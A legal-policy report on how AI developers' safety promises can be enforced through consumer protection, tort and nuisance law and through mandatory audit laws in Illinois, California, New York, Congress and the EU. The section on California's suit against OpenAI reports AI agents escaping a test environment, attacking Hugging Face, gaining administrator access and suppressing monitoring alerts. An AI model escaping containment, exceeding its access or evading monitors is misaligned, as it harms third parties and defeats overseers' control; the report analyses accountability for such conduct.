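Consumer protection law comes closest to an audit of safety promises, because it concerns what a company tells people. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a company acts deceptively if its claims or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers and would matter to their choices, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. A practice can also be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can enforce this Act.

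States have their own versions. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice is unlawful. The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can sue without finding an injured customer. A private person can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and can win an injunction or their money back, but not damages. Someone who subscribed to Tarnbrook's chatbot because the website promised testing for biological weapons could perhaps reclaim the price of the subscription. Someone on the free plan, or a member of the public who feared a pandemic, probably could not sue under this law.

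The law therefore gives a safety framework some force, but how much depends on the wording. "We test every model before release" is a statement of fact that becomes false the first time Tarnbrook skips a test. "We intend to test every model" is harder to attack, because a company may honestly change its plans. "We take safety seriously" is hard to audit and hard to prove false in court.

### Careless conduct and defective products

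A company is negligent if it owed someone a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it, and so caused harm that the law compensates. The injured person need not be a customer. A jury deciding what care was reasonable may consider the company's own safety policy and what its competitors do. Refusing an outside audit that other developers accept could therefore count against Tarnbrook, though it would not prove negligence by itself.

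Causation is often hard to prove, since another person's decision may come between the chatbot's answer and the injury. Negligence law also rarely compensates people who lose only money. In 2019, the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a large gas leak in the Los Angeles area could not recover lost income from the gas company when the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. If Tarnbrook's software disabled a bank's computers, the bank might sue for the damage, but a shop that could not take card payments that day would probably get nothing.

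Product liability can be easier to prove, because the plaintiff does not have to show carelessness. In California the plaintiff must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury during foreseeable use. Injured bystanders can sue as well as buyers. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a risk it knew or should have known about.

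Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a "product". In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app, but only over defects in the app, not the ideas its characters expressed. Because the question is open, plaintiffs usually plead several theories. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They added a claim under the Unfair Competition Law and named Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. Another plaintiff sued in April 2026 over a stalker's use of ChatGPT, according to Watwe's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. That plaintiff, apparently the stalker's target, wants the court to order safeguards against reinforcing delusions.

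A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive. The directive defines software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people can seek compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data.

### Public nuisance

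A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as safety or clean water. In California it must affect a community or a considerable number of people. Public officials can sue to abate it, which means asking a court to order the defendant to stop the harm and sometimes to pay for repairing it. A private person can sue only after suffering a special injury that the rest of the public did not.

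That rule is a serious obstacle for people whose concerns about AI are general. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a private plaintiff describes a federal lawsuit with claims for public nuisance, product liability, failure to warn and negligent design. The plaintiff mainly alleges that OpenAI removed safety measures and put commercial interests first. To succeed on the nuisance claim, a plaintiff like this would have to show an injury of their own, and federal courts require a concrete injury for the other claims too.

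Judges disagree about how far nuisance extends beyond its traditional subjects, such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. In 2017 a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable for promoting it for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, however, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product, partly because a manufacturer's liability might otherwise have no limit. An attorney general who sued over how a developer tests its models would have a partial answer to that concern, because software that escapes from a company's test environment is more like a chemical leaking from a factory than a product on a shelf.

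### What users accept in the terms of service

Users do accept one of the company's documents, the terms of service, usually by clicking a button. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 sent most disputes with US users to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Users had 30 days to opt out. The terms also barred class actions and capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous year.

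US courts generally enforce arbitration clauses. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court prevented California from invalidating class action bans in consumer arbitration agreements. Few people will arbitrate alone over a $20 subscription. Because the hearings are private, what one customer learns about a company's testing seldom reaches other customers.

The clause mostly binds only the people who accepted it. A state attorney general has not accepted it and can sue in open court. The US Supreme Court held in 2002 that a federal agency could seek money for a worker even though the worker had agreed to arbitrate. Under California law, a child's agreement does not usually bind parents who sue for their own loss after the child's death, though it may bind them when they pursue claims that belonged to the child. The Raines brought both kinds of claim. Minors can generally cancel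 their contracts.

Even adult users who accept such terms may still be able to sue other companies in court. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California refused to send to arbitration a claim that ChatGPT users brought against Microsoft, but dismissed their antitrust claim. In the claim that the judge kept out of arbitration, the users alleged that Microsoft had harmed OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing.

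Liability caps face stricter limits, mainly from two provisions of California's Civil Code. Section 1668 makes it against public policy for a contract to exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, willful injury to others, or violation of law, "whether willful or negligent". In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also forbids clauses that only limit damages for willful injury. A $100 cap therefore fails against a user who proves that Tarnbrook deliberately injured them. The court left companies free to limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract, so the cap would probably hold if the chatbot went offline for a week.

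Ordinary carelessness falls between these cases. California courts often enforce a signed release of negligence claims, for example at a gym. They usually refuse if the release covers gross negligence (an extreme departure from reasonable care) or if the business provides an essential service on terms the customer cannot negotiate. In the classic case, *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), a hospital required patients to give up negligence claims before it would admit them. A chatbot used for entertainment looks more like the gym, but one that a clinic uses to advise patients might look more like the hospital. A company also cannot disclaim strict liability to consumers for a defective product, which is another reason it matters whether a chatbot counts as a product.

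Section 3513 allows people to waive a law that exists solely for their own benefit, but "a law established for a public reason cannot be contravened by a private agreement." In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court relied on this section when it refused to enforce a provision in a credit card agreement that stopped customers from seeking, in any forum, an order to protect the public from false advertising. By the same reasoning, if a California statute required Tarnbrook to have its safety claims audited for the public's protection, no user could excuse the company from the audit by accepting its terms.

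### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. It is the first suit of its kind by a US state, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*. No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations.

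The case grew out of an incident in July, when AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, escaped an OpenAI test environment. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises Bonta's two claims. He alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by allowing its agents to access other people's systems without permission. He also argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a nuisance because it endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and its social value does not justify the potential harm.

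Much of California Attorney General Bonta's *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* contrasts OpenAI's assurances with its conduct. Bonta alleges that the company told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing its models. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. He also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies. The state can use any such breach as evidence that the public statements were false.

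Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but the ones Bonta describes are more serious. They include access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June and an episode in which agents gained administrator-level access to important OpenAI systems.

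The parties also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the state's investigative subpoena to September, while International Business Times UK dates it to October. Bonta says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has responded to the office's requests. The full list of incidents would help show whether the Hugging Face attack was exceptional, so a judge may have to decide how much of it OpenAI must hand over.

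Bonta wants injunctions that would change how OpenAI works, restitution of money or property it gained through unfair competition, and disgorgement of profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the judge counted every Californian who saw a misleading statement, the total could reach billions. The injunction may matter more than either amount, because judges can appoint an outside monitor to check that a defendant obeys an order, and the company could not withdraw the monitor's access.

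OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. TRT Haber reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their own models, which supports his point about the industry and could weaken the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless. These disclosures do not rebut the claim that OpenAI's statements about its own testing were false.

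OpenAI may also argue that assurances about "robust" monitoring are too general to mislead anyone, or that people do not choose ChatGPT based on how the company tests unreleased models. The second argument would not defeat the nuisance claim, which does not depend on what users believed.

The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on 22 November. A defendant in a California court normally has 30 days after service to respond, so the early coverage contains only the state's allegations and OpenAI's statements to the press. The suit is separate from the agreement Bonta's office made with OpenAI over its restructuring in 2025.

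### Other public cases

Most of the other state cases concern what ChatGPT does to its users. Florida sued on 1 June 2026, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims of deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and wants to hold Altman personally liable for allegedly reckless and willful conduct. OpenAI's charter could not protect him from that claim.

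Later that month OpenAI received a subpoena from several states about user safety, days after it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (Condon 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). On 14 October eight attorneys general each sued the company in their own state's courts. They allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

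In Canada, British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes the allegation that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. In the United States, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

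### Can outsiders enforce a duty if they cannot see the breach?

Suppose Tarnbrook skips the biological testing for one model but keeps telling customers that it tests every model. It has probably broken consumer protection law already. But no customer notices, nobody is injured, and the attorney general has no reason to investigate. Supporters of compulsory audits could fairly object that such a duty would go unenforced.

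The objection is weaker when a breach has a victim who notices it. Hugging Face saw that someone was attacking its systems and told OpenAI. But nobody outside OpenAI could have known how many other incidents there had been. Several sources of evidence other than an audit can fill part of that gap.

Incident reports can reveal failures without anyone having to ask. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. An auditor who visits once a year may learn of a failure months later, or never if it lies outside the sample. But the company first decides whether an event qualifies. Under the Act, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so many of OpenAI's 80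 incidents may not have required a report. The definition also covers some models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. This may be relevant to a case OpenAI disclosed in October, in which the Associated Press reports that its agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts.

Voluntary disclosures are useful to prosecutors too. Bonta relies on OpenAI's October disclosure and on a later company research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. This may tempt companies to publish less, because a developer that stayed silent about such problems would be harder to sue unless the law required it to disclose them.

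An auditor ordinarily sees what the contract allows and, if that access is inadequate, can only report the problem or resign. An attorney general can use a subpoena to demand information and can choose the questions without the company's agreement. If the company refuses, the attorney general can ask a judge to order it to comply, and a company that defies the order risks punishment for contempt. But someone has to suspect a problem first, and the OpenAI dispute shows how long a company can contest what it must produce. Investigators may also lack the expertise to judge a redacted test log.

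In **discovery**, the parties to a lawsuit can demand each other's documents and question witnesses under oath. This is the best way to find out what managers knew. An auditor might conclude that a company did not run a test, while a plaintiff's lawyer could obtain the messages in which someone decided to skip it and ask that person why. Both governments and private plaintiffs can use discovery, and private plaintiffs, unlike auditors, can win compensation. But discovery comes after an alleged harm, and judges can delay it until they have decided whether to dismiss the case. Companies often persuade courts to keep confidential documents from the public, and a settlement may end the case before anyone learns much.

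Lawmakers can also reduce how much evidence an injured person needs to see. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the injured person presents a plausible claim. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to prove otherwise. This makes it risky for a company to hide test records. These rules help only people who have been injured, so they would do nothing about a dangerous model that had not yet hurt anyone.

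**Whistleblowers** can reveal problems an auditor wouldn't know to ask about. Tarnbrook could give an auditor logs that left out the untested model, and an engineer on the safety team would know it was missing. California forbids employers to stop staff from reporting suspected violations of law to the government, so a confidentiality clause could not lawfully prevent the engineer from making such a report. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report certain catastrophic dangers, even if the company has broken no law. In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about an irreversible loss of control.

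Even with this protection, speaking up can hurt a whistleblower's career. The engineer also sees only part of the company and may not know whether another team ran the test, so an investigator would still have to check. If nobody at Tarnbrook comes forward, the most likely way to discover the skipped test is for an independent person to compare the list of released models with the test records, as auditors routinely do.

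## Which laws require an outside audit that the company cannot waive?

Illinois was the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. California and New York regulate the same companies without requiring an audit, and a federal bill that would require one is still before Congress. The European Union relies on a voluntary code, although the European Commission can evaluate models itself. Older audit laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, cover particular services and uses rather than the development of AI models.

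### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, on the 6th according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) or the 7th according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes large enough for the requirement to apply, if that is later.

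The audit requirement covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Suppose Tarnbrook PBC trains models of this size and has $2 billion in annual revenue. It could not avoid the requirement by moving the training to Tarnbrook Compute LLC, because the Act combines the revenue of companies under common control.

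The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses third parties to assess that risk, how it secures unreleased models against theft, and how it manages the dangers of using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

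Section 10 also requires a public report with each new model and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Under the enrolled text, the audit covers only part of the Act, although the law firm Cooley summarises it as covering all of it. An auditor need not check the duties to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections, except where the company's framework repeats them.

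The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", and must describe and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The report lists the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs the results. If Tarnbrook's framework promises to test every model for biological weapons risk, an auditor who finds a model without a test record would have to report it unless the omission was immaterial.

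Nothing in this list requires the auditor to decide whether the framework is good. The Act lists the subjects a framework must address but does not set the thresholds, so a company that promises little can pass the audit. The auditor's recommendations concern how to comply better, not how to make the models safer.

To keep the audit independent, the Act bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the results. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Illinois does not license auditors for this work, and the Act does not limit how many years a company can keep the same one.

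Auditors have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. But the company may impose security protocols, such as on-site-only review, limits on copying and note-taking, and confidentiality terms. The access clause mentions only materials, so an auditor who wanted to interview engineers or rerun a test would have to argue that accepted auditing standards require it.

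Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, but the Act does not entitle them to an unredacted one, even on request. The legislators apparently expected the state to obtain unredacted reports sometimes, perhaps by subpoena, because they exempted those reports from public records requests. The company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

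Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A company that fails to get the audit can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For Tarnbrook, $1 million would be 0.05% of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention withholding documents from an auditor, though the attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary documents is not the audit the Act requires.

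A company also violates the Act if it breaks its own framework, so the attorney general can use a published finding of non-compliance as evidence for a second penalty. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. This could make audits more useful to outsiders, but it also gives the company a reason to choose a lenient auditor and redact heavily.

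The company therefore keeps a good deal of control. It picks and pays the auditor, writes most of the standards the auditor applies, sets the security rules and makes the first decision about redactions. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The company cannot refuse to be audited. If Tarnbrook PBC's board relied on a charter clause to vote against the audit, the company would break Illinois law, and the directors could owe damages for a knowing violation.

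### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, passed in 2025) does not require an independent audit, and neither does New York's law, as Cooley points out. The California law has the same size thresholds as the Illinois Act and requires a similar framework. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could probably comply by disclosing that no outsider had tested the model.

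California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, a term that also appears in the federal proposals. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on 9 September 2026, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An analysis of an earlier version by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defines such an organisation as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise. In that version, a designated organisation could check whether an AI system complied with state law, or assess it against an "advanced safety standard".

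Designation could help a customer or a judge tell a competent auditor from a lenient one, but it does not require developers to commission audits. SB 53 does not require them either, so a developer like Tarnbrook could operate in California without ever hiring a designated organisation. As introduced in the Assembly in 2025, the bill AB 1405 would similarly have AI auditors enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not oblige developers to commission an audit.

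New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, leaves outside audits optional. It requires a framework and incident reports from large developers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced S10373, a bill to change that, on 15 May 2026, and the New York State Senate (2026) referred it to the Committee on Internet and Technology. Unless both chambers pass it by the end of 2026, when the two-year legislative session ends, he will have to introduce it again.

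S10373 would require each large developer to hire a third-party verifier every year. The verifier would report on four things:

- whether the company had followed its framework;
- which parts of the framework were too unclear to check properly;
- whether the company's redactions were lawful;
- whether its statements to the public and to officials were inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

An Illinois auditor should also look at redactions and public statements, since section 10 of that Act covers them, but S10373 requires the report to answer a specific question about each. The report must also answer a question about unclear wording, so the auditor of a company like Tarnbrook would have to comment on a promise of "appropriate testing".

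Under S10373, the verifier, not the company, would publish the summary, and the company would have to link to it. The state office that administers the law and the attorney general could inspect the unredacted report on request. Until the end of 2028, companies could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 2029, they would have to choose one accredited by the state office, which could revoke accreditation. The office could also stop a verifier's employees from moving straight to jobs at AI developers, since an auditor hoping for such a job might go easy on a future employer.

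### Why earlier bills lost their audits

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Legislators passed it in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected mainly that it covered models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

According to the policy memo *AI Audits* (2025), early drafts of SB 53 also required an audit, which would have started in 2030 and given auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary. Legislators removed the requirement on 2 September 2025, and the bill became law later that month. Similarly, one draft of the RAISE Act included an annual audit, a review of internal controls and a certificate signed by the lead auditor, but the next version dropped all three and relied on published safety protocols, test logs and incident reports. The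 memo attributes the trend to a wish to make the bills easier to pass.

Supporters of an audit requirement argue that companies follow their safety frameworks more closely when they know an outsider will check. *AI Audits* adds that regulators, insurers and customers are more likely to believe an independent finding than a company's account of itself. Public findings might also reduce the pressure to release untested models, since each company could see that its rivals were testing theirs. Without audits, regulators mostly learn about failures after the harm is done, and have to reconstruct what happened from whatever records the company kept.

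The evidence for this comes mostly from other industries. The memo cites the move to independent checks on the reliability of North American electricity grids after the 2003 blackout, and on car emissions in Europe after Volkswagen was caught cheating. But it acknowledges that nobody can be sure how much audits would improve AI safety. Engineers had agreed on how to measure exhaust gases long before anyone cheated, while there is no comparable agreement on how to measure the risk that a chatbot will help someone make a weapon.

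Opponents argue that audits expose trade secrets and that qualified auditors are scarce. They also worry that a company could produce documents for the auditor without becoming any safer. Developers also object to differing state laws, which might require them to present the same evidence in several formats on different deadlines.

To address the last objection, the memo proposes that a developer keep one dossier for each model, based on the report described in the EU's code of practice, and attach the few extra items that each state requires. A company could then satisfy several laws with one audit, but this would not help if only a handful of firms were competent to do it.

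Legislators could also require an outside assessment only after a specified event. *AI Audits* suggests a major capability upgrade, a safety incident, or evidence that a company's test logs are unreliable as triggers. This would spare most developers the yearly cost. However, the company would usually be the first to know about such an event, so it could avoid the assessment by not reporting it.

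The Illinois Act contains much of the language that New York had dropped, including the review of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. It is weaker in one respect than HB 3506, a bill Illinois legislators considered in 2025, which would have let the attorney general see the unredacted audit report. Michigan's HB 4668, introduced the same year, had a similar rule.

### The federal bills

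On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a text released for comment before being introduced as a bill. Under its main bargain, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months, and in return states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models. Both provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

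The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed the auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The IVOs would have verified that developers complied with the law and assessed whether the developers' safeguards were adequate, which goes further than the Illinois audit.

The draft's sponsors split it into separate bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The frontier safety provisions went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party, and shows the bill pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

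The July text creates two kinds of outside review. A "large" developer would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. To count as large, a company must have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own framework, but would have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents.

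A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

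That definition could let through a very dangerous model. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $500 billion in benefits but also sees a 10% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. A simple expected-value calculation puts the loss at $100 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. The text would allow this reasoning, though an IVO could reject it and regulations might set stricter minimum requirements.

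The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. Within 14 days, the company would have to say how it planned to respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the IVO would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend development or use of the model.

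After a critical report, the government would have few options short of an emergency order. The bill penalises a company that fails to answer an IVO's recommendations, but not one that answers and declines to follow them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, supports the bill but asks for stronger tools to make companies close gaps earlier.

Companies would choose their own IVO from those with a licence. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified failed to reach acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had already found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the company did not make. This would give IVOs a reason to be strict, since they could lose their licence over an overly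 generous report.

The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be liable at all. This would leave people injured by a careless assessment without a claim against the assessor, though supporters can reasonably argue that few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them.

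The July text gives developers no such safe harbour. A favourable IVO report would not protect Tarnbrook from negligence or consumer protection claims, though its lawyers would show the report to the jury.

The penalties are much higher than in Illinois. A developer that failed to hire an auditor or an IVO could owe up to $1 million a day, and a court could order it to comply. Very large developers would have to publish redacted IVO reports. The attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad.

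### Whether Congress will override the state laws

A company cannot waive a state audit requirement, but Congress can override, or "preempt", it. Section 9 of the July text would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Illinois audit requirement would almost certainly be preempted, and S10373 would serve no purpose. States could still regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws that do not target AI developers, such as the consumer protection law in California's suit against OpenAI.

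The sponsors have since proposed a revised version that would make the federal rules a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. Trahan released a summary of it on 19 November. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still unreleased.

Under that approach, someone would have to decide which law was more protective. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an audit under the Illinois law but not the federal bill, so the Illinois law would clearly be more protective. For the largest companies the comparison is harder, because federal reviewers would report twice a year on whether safeguards were adequate, while Illinois auditors would check compliance with a wider set of duties once a year. A judge might have to compare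 the laws clause by clause.

Under the Illinois Act, the state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter requirements, including independent audits. Developers that comply with it are then treated as complying with the Illinois Act. No such federal law exists yet.

Industry representatives want one national rule. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued at a Washington panel on 1 December that inconsistent state laws are especially costly for small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a stronger argument against state AI laws in general than against the Illinois audit, which no small business has to undergo. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600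 billion through 2035, mainly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

Opponents of preemption answer that states can act faster than Congress. On the same panel, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia criticised the proposed three-year limit on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". He was among 203 state lawmakers who wrote against the freeze in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, would accept a national law if it matched the strongest state protections.

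The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that state AI laws give way when they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the objection from Butler's group that neither the president nor the commission can override a state law on their own authority. Developers should expect to comply with the Illinois Act unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

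Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined package in December, but at the end of November the sponsors were still rewriting the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judge that states may still move faster than the new Congress. A new version of the bill would probably preserve more state law than the July text.

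### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful models and reduce serious risks, but it does not require them to hire an outside auditor to check this work. These duties, in Article 55, apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act requires third-party audits only for some systems it classes as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems.

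A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 covers outside assessment of general-purpose models. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a company gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. According to *AI Audits*, the company must include any available results from independent evaluators and independent security reviewers, or explain why it has none.

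The code's appendix on evaluations goes further and commits each signatory to having qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own internal testing. The company does not need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a suitable reference model, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after looking early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

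These exceptions leave the company considerable room, because it first decides whether two models are comparable and whether a candidate is qualified. The AI Office can question these decisions when it reads the report. For security, the code recommends regular independent reviews, along with exercises in which testers try to break in.

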